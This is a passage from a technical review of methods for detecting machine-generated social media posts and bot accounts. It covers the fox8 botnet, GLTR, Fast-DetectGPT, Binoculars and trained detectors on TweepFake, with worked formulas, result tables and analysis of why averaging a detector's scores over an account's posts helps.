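The result supports the argument only indirectly. Botometer considers much more than wording, so the ordinary profiles and varied activity may have misled it as much as the fluent posts did. It was also doing the task it was built for, finding automated accounts. The result shows that what Botometer had learned from older bots did not transfer to a newer kind of bot, whereas the argument concerns transfer from recognising bots to recognising generated text. A classifier trained on the same kind of labels and given only the text seems unlikely to do better, but the fox8 study did not test one.

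#### The text detectors' scores

Detectors designed to recognise generated text also had trouble with fox8, so training for the right task does not guarantee success. Yang and Menczer tried two early ones, GPTZero and an AI text classifier that OpenAI released in January 2023.

The web page for OpenAI's classifier required at least 1,000 characters, so the researchers first joined each account's tweets into one long text. Most of these texts scored near zero on a scale of 0 to 100, meaning the classifier classified them as human-written. When the researchers then found a way to submit single tweets, the refusals correctly got very high scores, but the scores of the bots' other tweets were spread over the whole scale. GPTZero gave almost everything, including the refusals, a near-zero probability of being machine-generated.

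Averaging OpenAI's scores for single tweets across each account worked better. The bots averaged 57.7, and a comparison group of 1,140 human accounts averaged 48.6. With a cut-off of 52.7, the method reached an F1 of 0.84. That figure is somewhat inflated because Yang and Menczer chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1 on these same accounts.

The cut-off flagged 815 (41%) of 1,986 accounts drawn from a random sample of tweets in May 2023. Only a few of the 250 accounts with the highest scores looked suspicious on inspection. Many of the others had just one or two very short tweets to judge. "Thank you" and "amen" each scored more than 60.

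Fox8 is one network, and researchers found it only because its operator was careless. Yang and Menczer also could not confirm that ChatGPT wrote all of the bots' posts, so some low scores for individual tweets may have been correct.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

No published study seems to have trained a classifier on posts with account-level labels and then tested it on posts whose individual origins are known. The claim that such a classifier misses generated text therefore rests on indirect evidence.

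The closest experiment classifies accounts instead of posts. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, trained detectors on TwiBot-22 and tested them on four simulated networks whose bots were driven by language models. One detector used an LSTM to read an account's text. Another, the graph detector BotRGCN, also used the connections between accounts. The table shows plain accuracy.

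| Accounts in the test | Text detector | Graph detector |
|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-22 | 69.7% | 81.6% |
| OASIS | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| EvoBot | 58.8% | 88.5% |
| BotSim-24 | 50.8% | 89.9% |
| GraphMind, smaller model | 50.8% | 72.4% |
| GraphMind, larger model | 46.7% | 70.5% |

The text detector did worse on every simulation than on TwiBot-22, as expected if a detector trained on bot-account labels misses generated text. On the GraphMind data, which contain 1,000 bots and 1,000 humans, it did about as well as random guessing.

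On OASIS, the text detector's accuracy fell by little more than a point. It did far better there than on BotSim-24, although Bu and colleagues list the same language model, ChatGPT-3.5, for both. Generated wording alone therefore cannot explain the difference. The prompts, subjects and simulated profiles may all have mattered, but the experiment changed them together, so it cannot separate their effects.

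The detector was mediocre even on TwiBot-22. Humans far outnumber bots in that dataset, so the detector's accuracy on it isn't directly comparable with its accuracy on evenly balanced data. Several figures for detectors based on account details are identical to the decimal for EvoBot and GraphMind, which looks like a copying error. The duplication doesn't affect the columns shown here, but it makes the results as a whole less trustworthy.

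*BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the BotSim-24 dataset, also reports that methods that work on older bot datasets do worse on BotSim-24. The graph detector in Bu and colleagues' experiment is an exception, with higher accuracy on BotSim-24 than on TwiBot-22.

To test whether bot-account labels cause a detector to miss generated text, a researcher could train one classifier on the tweets in cresci-2017 and an identical one on tweets with reliable post-level labels, then give both the same new set of human and generated posts, matched for date, subject and length. If only the classifier trained on bot labels failed, the labels would be the likely cause. If both failed, the posts might be too short or the generator too good. If both succeeded, at least one of the premises would be wrong.

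### Finding AI-powered bots by their behaviour

An AI-powered bot account's behaviour may give it away however well it writes. Yang and Menczer thought the fox8 accounts' shared links and hashtags and their interactions with one another were enough to detect them. In Bu and colleagues' experiment, the graph detector did better on three of the simulations than on the data it came from. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) reports that the F1 scores of two detectors based on account features fell by only 0.05 and 0.03 on bots driven by language models.

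Operators can respond, though. The GraphMind bots imitate human networks when choosing whom to follow, and the graph detector was about 70% accurate on them. The *TeleTwin* experiments planted campaigns written by a language model among real Telegram messages. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, dropped the links or spread out its posts. Comparing messages by meaning still exposed the loud campaigns, even across languages, but missed the quiet ones. It also produced false alarms more often for some political perspectives than others.

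The objection is a good reason not to rely on wording alone when looking for bots. It does not justify using the text classifier to detect generated text, because identifying an account as automated does not establish which of its posts a model wrote.

### Retraining on newer bots

Developers could also add AI-powered bots to the training data, which is the obvious fix if Botometer missed fox8 because it had not been trained on similar accounts. In *Automatic Detection of Bot-generated Tweets*, Tourille, Sow and Popescu (2022) found that their classifier's ability to generalise depended heavily on its training dataset, and that automatically enlarging that dataset consistently improved results. Detectors aimed at bots driven by language models, such as *TRACE-Bot* (2026), already exist.

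New training data would probably help, but it can have the same faults as the old. Yang and Menczer published the fox8 bot accounts together with 1,140 human accounts from four older datasets. This was a sensible choice because other researchers had collected the human accounts' tweets years before ChatGPT existed, so people almost certainly wrote them. But the bots mostly promote cryptocurrency, and their tweets are years newer. A classifier could do well by noticing mentions of NFTs or recent events, much as the one-question rule did with earthquakes.

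Giving each post its account's label would add a further error. More than a third of the fox8 bots' tweets were retweets or quotes, so many posts labelled "bot" would contain words that somebody else had written. Yang and Menczer removed the retweets before running the text detectors. A developer who keeps only the posts that a model composed, and matches them with similar human posts, can expect a better detector of generated text. But the labels then describe how each post was produced, so the argument against account labels no longer applies.

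### Account labels that record authorship

Fagni and colleagues labelled the tweets in TweepFake by account too, yet researchers use the dataset to train detectors of generated text. Labelling whole accounts therefore cannot by itself explain why a detector trained on bot-account labels may miss generated text.

TweepFake's labels work because they record what the bots' makers said about how the tweets were written. If all of an account's posts have the same origin, a label for the account is also correct for each post. In TweepFake, the probability that a post comes from a bot is nearly the same as the probability that its text is generated, because the bots publish generated text and the people they imitate presumably wrote their own.

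Labels on individual posts can also record the wrong thing. Lundberg and colleagues judged tweets one by one, but their "autogenerated" class included weather reports made from templates, so a classifier trained on it could learn to recognise templates. Whether labels apply to posts or accounts matters mainly when an account mixes text from different sources. For example, the fox8 bots also retweeted, and a person may write some posts and ask a chatbot for others.

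## How detectors of generated text judge a short post

A text detector uses only a post's wording to estimate the probability that a program wrote it. Most detectors are either training-free or trained. Training-free detectors, also called zero-shot detectors, use an existing language model to measure how predictable the words are, and need labelled examples only to set a cut-off. Trained detectors learn to distinguish generated text from human writing using thousands of labelled posts.

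### Ranking each word

A detector can use a language model to rate a text by looking up the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) starts from the observation that generators usually favour the most likely tokens, which seems necessary for fluent text. People also choose likely words most of the time, but they pick unlikely ones more often than generators do.

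Suppose a model allows only four words at each position, and their probabilities are always 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. It rates two posts that both begin with "my".

| Post | Probability of each word after "my" | Rank of each word |
|---|---|---|
| my train is late again | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| my train smells odd again | 0.5, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | 1, 3, 2, 1 |

A word's rank is one plus the number of words the model rated as more probable. Every word in the first post had a rank of 1, but only two words in the second did, so the first looks more like generated text.

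GLTR colours each word in a text by how highly a language model ranks it as the next word. The model's top 10 choices appear in green, the rest of the top 100 in yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 in red and all others in purple. Models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, and human writing usually contains some red and purple. In Gehrmann and colleagues' tests, human texts used words from outside GPT-2's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated texts did.

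A simple classifier trained on the share of words in each colour reached an AUC of 0.87, against 0.71 for one that used the average probability of the words and 0.63 for one that counted which words occurred. The experiment used 50 documents from each of three human and three machine sources, and the classifier was always tested on sources it had not seen. In a separate experiment, 35 students identified 54% of texts correctly without the colours and 72% with them. These were passages from articles, not posts.

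The method can fail on weak generators. Gehrmann and colleagues mention a 2008 study that found the opposite of their result, and they attribute the difference to improvements in language models since then. A Markov chain's "my train is asleep again" might therefore pass as human, because "asleep" is a very unlikely word there.

### Fast-DetectGPT

Some subjects are hard to predict no matter who writes about them, so a low probability isn't enough to show that a person wrote a post. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, address this by comparing the words in a text with other words that could have appeared in the same places. Their score is

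d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here p(x) is the probability that a scoring model gives the whole text, so log p(x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of alternative versions of the text, 10,000 by default. A sampling model, which may be the same as the scoring model, makes each version by drawing a random token for every position. A high score means the actual words were more probable than the alternatives.

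In the invented example, the same model can do both jobs. Base-2 logarithms keep the numbers simple, and the choice of base does not affect the score. The four possible words have log-probabilities of −1, −2, −3 and −3. Weighted by each word's probability, their average is −1.75 and their variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 0.6875. For a text four words long, μ is 4 × −1.75 = −7, and σ is the square root of 4 × 0.6875, or about 1.66.

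- "my train is late again" has a log-probability of −4, so d = (−4 + 7) / 1.66 = 1.8.
- "my train smells odd again" has a log-probability of −7, so d = (−7 + 7) / 1.66 = 0.

On real news passages, Bao and colleagues found that generated texts typically scored around 3 and human ones close to 0.

The sampling model draws each token based on the original tokens before it, not the alternatives it has already drawn. The alternatives therefore don't form sensible sentences, but the models have to process the text only once. An earlier method, DetectGPT, made about a hundred altered versions of the text. Each changed only about 15% of the tokens, but the scoring model had to process every version separately. In one comparison, DetectGPT took 22 hours to do what Fast-DetectGPT did in four minutes.

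Subtracting μ greatly improves detection. When one model does both the sampling and the scoring, −μ is the total entropy of its next-word predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. In tests on text from five older models, log-probability alone had an average AUC of 0.87, and entropy alone had 0.50, no better than guessing. Fast-DetectGPT, which combines the two, reached 0.99.

The detector in those tests used the same model that had generated the text. A platform seldom knows which model generated a post, so Bao and colleagues also used two small, older models to detect text from newer ones. The average AUC was 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.91 for GPT-4, again on passages longer than most posts.

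The score also depends on how the generator selects words. If it drew every token at exactly the scoring model's probabilities, its texts would score zero on average. The method works because generators usually produce likely words more often than those probabilities imply.

### Binoculars

An unusual prompt can make generated text look unpredictable to a detector that does not have the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem, after a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. "Capybara" and "astrophysics" go together naturally given that request, but a perplexity test run without it could mistake the strange combination for human writing.

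Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Binoculars compares it with cross-perplexity, the surprise to be expected if another model had chosen the words. It calls one model the observer and the other the performer:

log PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ log q(xᵢ)

log X-PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log qᵢ(v)

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

L is the number of tokens, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the performer gave to the token in position i. In the second line, v is each token that could have appeared in position i, and pᵢ(v) and qᵢ(v) are the probabilities that the observer and the performer gave it. Low values of B suggest generated text. Hans and colleagues' general formula takes the perplexity from the observer instead, but the version above, as set out in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026), matches their experiments and published code.

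Suppose the invented model is the performer, and an observer gives the same four words probabilities of 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125. The log cross-perplexity is then 0.375 × 1 + 0.375 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.875. The log-perplexity is 1 for the post about the late train and 1.75 for the one about the smell, so their scores are 1 / 1.875 = 0.53 and 1.75 / 1.875 = 0.93. The post about the late train again looks more like a machine's work.

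GPT-4's passage about the capybara had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human text. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.901, so the detector correctly classified it as machine-generated. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged only 0.01% of human texts, Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays. Binoculars was not trained on ChatGPT's output and used two versions of Falcon, a smaller open model.

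Hans and colleagues stress that the score measures how likely it is that a similar language model could have produced the text. A model can also produce passages it has memorised, so a Bible verse might look generated even when a person typed it.

### Why a short post gives a noisy score

A single surprising word can change the score of a ten-word post considerably, but it matters little among five hundred. The Fast-DetectGPT formula shows how fast the uncertainty shrinks. Suppose each word of a generated post has a log-probability that is m higher, on average, than that of the alternatives, and the alternatives have a standard deviation of s per word. Over n words, the advantage adds up to n × m. The standard deviation grows only to √n × s, because high and low values partly cancel out. The average score of generated posts is therefore

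√n × m / s

Doubling the score requires four times as many words. Suppose a generator picks the invented model's top word 70% of the time, the next word 20% and each of the others 5%. Its average log-probability is −1.4, against −1.75 for the alternatives, so m is 0.35. Since s is 0.83, generated posts score 0.42 × √n on average. Suppose people choose words at the model's probabilities, which gives their posts an average score of zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, which is only a rough approximation for ten words, the detector performs as follows.

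| Words in the post | Average score of generated posts | AUC | Recall when 1% of human posts are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 11% |
| 25 | 2.1 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 100 | 4.2 | 0.9995 | 99% |

At 25 words, about the length of a tweet, the AUC looks excellent, yet a cautious moderator would miss most of the generated posts.

The calculation assumes that words contribute independently, but they don't. If a post is about an astrophysicist capybara, many of its words will be surprising for that one reason, and writing more about the capybara does not cancel the effect. The calculation also assumes that m is the same throughout, but a model has little context when it rates the first few words of any text, and a short post may contain few others. A reply is even harder to judge if the detector doesn't have the message it answers. If m is zero, a longer post doesn't help, because the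 generator then chooses words much as people do.

Experiments mostly support the theory that longer text is easier to detect. When Bao and colleagues cut ChatGPT's stories to various lengths, detectors generally did better on the longer versions. With GPT-4's stories, Fast-DetectGPT still improved steadily with length, but DetectGPT got worse beyond 90 words, and the trained detectors got worse as the passages grew. The benefit of more text therefore depends on the detector. Hans and colleagues cite theoretical work that similarly concludes that any imperfect imitation of human writing can in principle be detected given enough samples, though a perfect one could not.

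Editing can also weaken the signal, because the changed words no longer come from the generator. If a person rewrote half the words in the invented example, the average score would halve, and the post would need four times as many words to make up for it. Detectors trained only on unedited posts may also do worse on edited ones. However, Gehrmann and colleagues point out that deliberately unlikely wording makes a text less coherent, so it may be less convincing to human readers.

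### Thirteen trained detectors

Fagni and colleagues compared 13 trained detectors on TweepFake, the collection of tweets actually posted by 23 bots and the 17 people they imitated. Their 2021 results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the same types of detector.

The simplest counted words. Each word in a tweet received a weight, known as TF-IDF, which in its basic form is

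weight = times the word occurs in the tweet × log(number of tweets / number of tweets containing the word)

A word that occurs in every tweet gets a weight of zero, because log(1) is zero, while a rare word gets a high weight. A classifier then learns which words are more common in generated tweets and adds up the evidence from the words in each tweet. It ignores word order, so it treats "my train is late" and "is my train late" as identical. Before counting words, Fagni and colleagues removed hashtags and replaced every link and username with a standard marker, which kept these classifiers from relying on particular websites or usernames.

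Three other detectors used BERT to turn each tweet into a list of numbers that represents its words in context, then passed that list to the same kinds of classifier. Three more worked on characters. The first was a convolutional network (CNN) that looked for patterns in runs of three, four or five characters. The second used a GRU, a relative of the LSTM, to process the tweet in both directions, and the third combined the CNN and the GRU. These networks can pick up habits of spelling and punctuation, and they don't need a pretrained language model, which makes them useful for languages that lack one.

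The remaining four were fine-tuned language models. The researchers took models already trained extensively on general text, added a layer that outputs "human" or "bot", and trained the whole network for three passes through the labelled tweets. RoBERTa, the most successful, is a version of BERT trained on much more text.

| What the detector used | Accuracy of each detector |
|---|---|
| Word counts | Random forest 0.772, logistic regression 0.804, support vector machine 0.811 |
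| Numbers from BERT | Random forest 0.827, logistic regression 0.835, support vector machine 0.842 |
| Characters | GRU 0.830, CNN and GRU 0.837, CNN 0.851 |
| Fine-tuned language model | XLNet 0.877, DistilBERT 0.887, BERT 0.891, RoBERTa 0.896 |

Guessing would have scored 0.5, so vocabulary alone helped a great deal in telling generated posts from human ones. RoBERTa scored 8.5 percentage points higher than the best word-count method, which cut the number of errors by almost half.

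#### The trouble with GPT-2 tweets

Detection accuracy varies widely between generators, which the overall scores don't show. *Deepfake Tweets Automatic Detection* (Frej, Kamiński and colleagues, 2024) reports that RoBERTa recognised practically all of the tweets by RNNs and 95% of those by mixed or unknown methods, but only 74% of those by GPT-2. It classified 89% of the human tweets correctly. Fagni and colleagues checked some of the tweets by hand and found GPT-2's harder to label than the RNNs'.

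The character-level GRU recognised more of the GPT-2 tweets than any other detector. Fagni and colleagues suggest that such networks might handle the order of a short text slightly better than newer designs. A simpler possible explanation is that the GRU was more likely to label any tweet as a bot's, which increases both correct detections and false alarms. It wrongly flagged 26% of the human tweets, while RoBERTa flagged 11%.

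Frej and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested several more detectors on TweepFake, including two versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. The table also gives the balanced accuracy for telling GPT-2 tweets from human ones.

| Detector | GPT-2 tweets | Human tweets | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, version 1 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
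| XLM-RoBERTa, version 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Characters, CNN and GRU | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The character network beats RoBERTa on GPT-2 tweets but comes last when human tweets are also counted. This result isn't conclusive because the network differs from Fagni and colleagues' GRU, but claims that character networks are better at detecting GPT-2 need a comparison at the same false positive rate.

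#### Could the detectors have recognised the accounts?

The scores on TweepFake could be misleadingly high if tweets from the same accounts appeared in both the training and the test data. Fagni and colleagues' article does not explain how they divided the tweets, but this is fairly clear from its figures.

The test data included 484 tweets from bots that used mixed or unknown methods. The dataset had five such bots, with 52, 946, 1,030, 1,289 and 1,523 tweets. No combination of whole accounts adds up to 484, so the test data must have contained only part of at least one account. The 484 tweets are exactly a tenth of the group's total, and the test data also contained about a tenth of the GPT-2 and RNN tweets. Frej and colleagues used 80% of the tweets for training, 10% for adjusting their detectors and 10% for testing, to allow a direct comparison with the earlier results. The researchers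 almost certainly divided the tweets at random, which would have put tweets from every large account in both the training and test data.

The dataset contains equal numbers of imitations and real tweets by the people imitated, so a detector could not have scored well just by recognising the topics those people tweet about. A detector that could tell only that a tweet sounded like Donald Trump or one of his imitators would have been right half the time.

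A detector could still have learned how a particular bot differed from the person it imitated. One bot might keep repeating the same phrase, or never mention recent events because it was trained on old tweets. Such clues would help identify that bot's other tweets, but probably not anyone else's. The published accuracies therefore measure how well the detectors recognise new tweets from familiar accounts. To test them on unfamiliar accounts, a researcher would have to leave some bots, and the people they imitate, out of the training data. RoBERTa missed a quarter of the GPT-2 tweets even though it was trained on examples from the same accounts, so there is little reason to expect it to do better on an unfamiliar GPT-2 bot.

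### Improvements, and the arrival of GPT-3

Mahdipour Saravani and colleagues raised the accuracy on TweepFake from 0.90 to 0.92, a difference of about 50 tweets in a test set of roughly 2,560. Their detector added several layers to a version of BERT trained on tweets about COVID-19, to summarise its output. The same BERT model scored 0.92 without those layers, so they mattered little. When the researchers kept one set of added layers but replaced the tweet-trained BERT with a general one, accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.88. Most of the gain seems to have come from training on the way people write on Twitter.

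In *On pushing DeepFake Tweet Detection capabilities to the limits*, Gambini, Fagni and colleagues (2022) tuned and combined the best existing detectors, which improved results, particularly on GPT-2 tweets. When they then tested detectors on tweets by GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, the accuracy of every detector dropped sharply.

*Detecting Generated Text and Attributing Language Model Source with Fine-tuned Models* (Gambini, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2023) reports that a version of XLNet trained on tweets by people, GPT-2 and older generators had still recognised GPT-3 tweets with 82.1% accuracy. *Digital Sentinels* (2024), a University of Pisa doctoral thesis that grew out of work on TweepFake, puts the best detector's accuracy at about 93.4%. If both figures are overall accuracies on balanced data, accuracy fell by around 11 percentage points with the new generator. XLNet's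 partial success fits another 2022 finding, that GPT-3's tweets were much closer to human ones than GPT-2's were but still shared some hidden features with the output of older generators.

In 2023, Gambini and colleagues also tried giving a detector several kinds of evidence. Their network combined 51 measurements of style, such as average word length, with numbers from a language model trained on tweets and a character CNN. They trained it on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents, then tested it on reviews and news. It reached an F1 of 0.715, compared with 0.616 for a fine-tuned version of BERTweet, a model trained on English tweets. Both figures are far below the scores on TweepFake, but the data was different and the generators were newer, so the change of subject matter may not be the only cause.

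### What researchers use in 2026

TweepFake's detectors are now baselines at best, and so are the language models behind the original training-free methods. Researchers have kept those methods' formulas but replaced the models. *SPADE* (2026), for example, runs both Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with pairs of models from the Falcon, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. An advantage of training-free methods is that operators can switch to a newer model without collecting labelled posts, although they will need to check the cut-off.

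Newer methods extract other signals from the same probabilities. One that *SPADE* also tests, called NTS, rates a text at a high and a low temperature and uses the difference. Temperature is a setting that makes a model's probabilities more even when it is high and concentrates them on the likeliest words when it is low. DNA-DetectLLM, from 2025, extends Binoculars by asking how far a text is from the one the model would have preferred. At each position, it takes the performer's most probable token and measures the surprise of that token too. Its score, as *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* gives it, is

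D = (log PPL of the text + log PPL of the preferred tokens) / (2 × log X-PPL)

with a minus sign in front if high scores are to mean generated text. In the invented example, the preferred word always has a log-perplexity of 1. The post about the late train scores (1 + 1) / 3.75 = 0.53, as before, and the one about the smell scores (1.75 + 1) / 3.75 = 0.73.

Other methods combine detectors. *FIBER* (2026) uses the Fast-DetectGPT score as its main evidence and adds the results of other detectors. It keeps that score as a number instead of converting it to a yes or no at the start, so a borderline post is still treated as borderline when the other results are added.

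Another method is to ask a language model directly whether a post looks generated. *CrisisFake* (2026), which applies Binoculars to social media posts about disasters, also tests this approach. Its prompt tells the model to consider only the text, and not to assume that emotional language, spelling mistakes, hashtags, emojis or polished writing indicate either a human or a machine author. The model's answer does not come from an explicit formula, so only testing can show how reliable it is, using posts from generators and accounts that its developers did not choose to suit it.

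## How detectors perform on new generators, whole accounts and campaigns

Deployed detectors have to classify posts from generators and accounts that their developers did not choose. In June 2026, Trokhymovych and colleagues tested how well detectors do this by training several on imitations of real Reddit and Telegram users, then running them on tweets from the fox8 botnet, which were not in any detector's training data.

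### Imitating real users

Trokhymovych and colleagues chose up to 200 users from each Reddit community or Telegram channel, all of whom had taken part in at least 15 discussion threads. They sorted each user's threads by date and set aside the newest half, up to 20 threads, for the imitations. A language model then used some of the older threads to write a persona that described the user and listed the languages they wrote in and the subjects they liked and disliked.

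A second model received the persona and one of the newer threads. It had to write what the user would most likely have posted at the point where the user actually replied, at about the same length as the real reply. The researchers tested this with and without conversational context. This context was the five older threads most similar to the current one, which showed how the user had responded in comparable discussions. The researchers also replaced curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, unless the user had used them before, because such characters can reveal that a language model wrote the text.

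The imitations came from two generators, a version of Gemma with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and a version of Qwen with 235 billion. Each real message could have up to four imitations. This produced 263,594 pairs from 73,521 real messages by 6,326 users in 17 languages.

In earlier datasets, the generators mostly reworked existing text. MultiSocial covers 22 languages and five platforms, and most of its generated posts are real posts that a language model rephrased. AIGTBench is English-only, and its models polished existing texts, answered questions or expanded summaries. Trokhymovych and colleagues compared their own detectors with one trained on each of these datasets. They also tested three training-free detectors, including GECScore, which has a language model correct a post's grammar and treats a lack of corrections as a sign of machine writing.

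The table gives AUCs. For the last column, the researchers averaged the scores of each account's posts.

| Detector | Held-out imitations | Single fox8 posts | Whole fox8 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECScore | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.811 |
| Binoculars | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.672 |
| OSM-Det, trained on AIGTBench | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on MultiSocial | 0.700 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
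| Measurements of style, trained on the imitations | 0.858 | 0.602 | 0.907 |
| mBERT, trained on the imitations | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 3, trained on the imitations | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on the imitations | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |

### Single posts from fox8

XLM-RoBERTa was the best detector on the held-out imitations, with an AUC of 0.969. That test used unfamiliar people but the same two generators as the training data. On fox8, where the platform, the generator and many of the subjects were also new, the AUC fell to 0.714.

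Detectors trained on the older collections lost even more. The MultiSocial detector's AUC fell from 0.974 on MultiSocial to 0.582 on fox8, and OSM-Det's fell from 0.999 on AIGTBench to 0.620 on fox8. Trokhymovych and colleagues conclude that training on rephrased text prepares detectors poorly for posts by real bots. Consistent with this, they found that the MultiSocial detector transferred well to AIGTBench (AUC 0.935), another collection in which models had largely reworked existing text.

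Some of the fall on fox8 may come from its labels, which apply to whole accounts rather than individual tweets. About 38% of the bots' tweets were retweets or quotes, and the researchers do not mention removing them. If all of these stayed in the test and scored like human posts, an AUC of 0.714 would correspond to about 0.85 on the tweets the bots composed, still well below 0.969.

Trokhymovych and colleagues also warn that fox8 is an easy test. Its bots exposed themselves by posting ChatGPT's refusals, and their text predates today's better generators. A detector that does well on fox8 may therefore struggle with more advanced bots. The refusals cannot have raised the scores much, because they make up less than 1% of the bots' tweets in the dataset. The larger concern is that operators who left them in probably took little care over their other posts.

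### Length, generator and context

Longer messages were easier to classify. On the held-out imitations, XLM-RoBERTa's AUC was 0.920 for messages of up to 50 characters, 0.976 for those of 50 to 150 and 0.990 for longer ones. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC rose from 0.620 on the shortest messages to 0.781 on the longest. OSM-Det instead did best on medium-length messages.

Messages from Qwen, the larger generator, were harder to detect than Gemma's. XLM-RoBERTa was trained on both generators' messages, and its AUC was only slightly lower on Qwen's (0.961) than on Gemma's (0.978). The detector trained on MultiSocial had not been trained on either generator's messages, and its AUC fell from 0.812 on Gemma's to 0.596 on Qwen's. Trokhymovych and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the generators, but the two models come from different companies, so other differences between them could also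 explain it. Using a detector from the generator's own model family does not guarantee success. Binoculars ran on two smaller Qwen models, yet its AUC was lower on Qwen's messages (0.607) than on Gemma's (0.727).

Conversational context also made imitations harder to detect. When the generator had examples of how the user replied in similar threads, XLM-RoBERTa's AUC dropped from 0.986 to 0.953, meaning it wrongly ranked 4.7% of pairs of human and generated messages, up from 1.4%. Messages written with context averaged 130 characters instead of 143, which may explain a little of the drop.

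Results were similar across all languages except Chinese. XLM-RoBERTa's AUC was only 0.733 for Chinese, compared with at least 0.932 for each of the other 16 languages. An average over all 17 would therefore overstate how well the detector works on Chinese posts. The researchers don't explain the gap.

### Why averaging an account's posts helps

On fox8, averaging scores over each account's posts raised the AUC of the three fine-tuned language models from about 0.72 to between 0.94 and 0.99. Averaging partly cancels the chance errors on single posts, much as a longer post partly cancels those on single words, but it preserves the average difference between bots and humans.

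A simple calculation shows how large the gain could be. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that they vary equally for bots and humans, and that the errors on different posts are independent. If A is the AUC for one post, the AUC for the average of n posts is then

AUC over n posts = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(A))

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For an AUC of 0.72, Φ⁻¹ gives 0.583. Multiplying this by the square root of 20 gives 2.61. Since Φ(2.61) is about 0.995, twenty posts should be enough for almost perfect ranking.

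Trokhymovych and colleagues tested this by drawing posts at random from each fox8 account. With 20 posts per account, mBERT's AUC was about 0.97, up from 0.72. The detector therefore ranked about 3% of pairs wrongly, compared with the calculated 0.5%.

#### Errors that posts share

The most likely reason for the gap is that a detector's errors on posts from the same account are correlated. Somebody who writes neat, formal sentences may get a high score on every post, so scoring more of their posts doesn't correct the mistake. A bot with an unusual prompt may likewise get low scores throughout.

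If ρ is the correlation between the errors on two posts from the same account, the formula becomes

AUC over n posts = Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)))

A correlation of only 0.05 lowers the prediction for 20 posts to 0.97, because those posts then provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones. Each additional post also helps less than the last, because the square root can never exceed 1/√ρ, or about 4.5 here.

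The three fine-tuned models probably differ in how much their errors are shared across an account's posts. Gemma 3 was marginally the best on single posts but had the lowest AUC of the three on accounts. By the first formula, averaging all of an account's posts helped Gemma 3 only as much as averaging about 7 independent posts would, compared with about 11 for XLM-RoBERTa and 15 for mBERT, although bot accounts had 131 posts on average and human accounts had 191. These estimates are rough because real scores need not follow a bell curve, but they show that a detector's result on single posts is not enough to predict how well it will classify accounts.

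Averaging also magnifies differences that have nothing to do with authorship. For example, the fox8 bots' tweets are newer than the human ones and cover different subjects. If either difference shifts the scores slightly in the same direction on most posts, averaging turns it into a strong signal. The imitations of Reddit and Telegram users are a fairer test, because the real and generated messages came from the same threads. Averaging still raised XLM-RoBERTa's AUC there, from 0.969 to 0.993, although the test included no new generators.

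#### Accounts with only some generated posts

Trokhymovych and colleagues did not test accounts that mix human and generated posts. Such accounts should be much harder to recognise, because the human posts bring their average closer to that of ordinary users. If half of an account's posts are generated, the average difference halves, and the detector needs about four times as many posts as it would for a fully generated account. If a tenth are generated, it needs about a hundred times as many.

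The table extends the calculation to accounts with 20 posts, assuming a single-post AUC of 0.72. The last column uses the correlation of about 0.05 that fits mBERT's result on fox8.

| Share of posts that are generated | AUC with independent errors | AUC with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.995 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.57 |

A moderator could judge an account by its highest-scoring post instead of its average score. This would help catch someone who writes most of their own posts but occasionally pastes in a chatbot's. However, the more posts an account has, the more likely the detector is to wrongly flag at least one. If it wrongly flags 1% of human posts and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one post from about 18% of people who have written 20 posts, and from about 63% of those who have written 100.

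### Disaster posts in four versions

The fox8 labels leave some doubt about why detectors did badly on single posts. *CrisisFake* avoids this problem because the researchers produced the generated posts themselves. They started with 3,000 posts that people had written about nine disasters, including Hurricane Harvey, and made three more versions of each.

| Version | How the researchers obtained it | Label |
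|---|---|---|
| Original | A person wrote it | Human |
| Proofread | A model corrected only spelling, grammar and punctuation | Human |
| Generated | A model wrote a new post from a list of facts | AI |
| Emotional | A model added fear, sadness, anger or hope to the generated post | AI |

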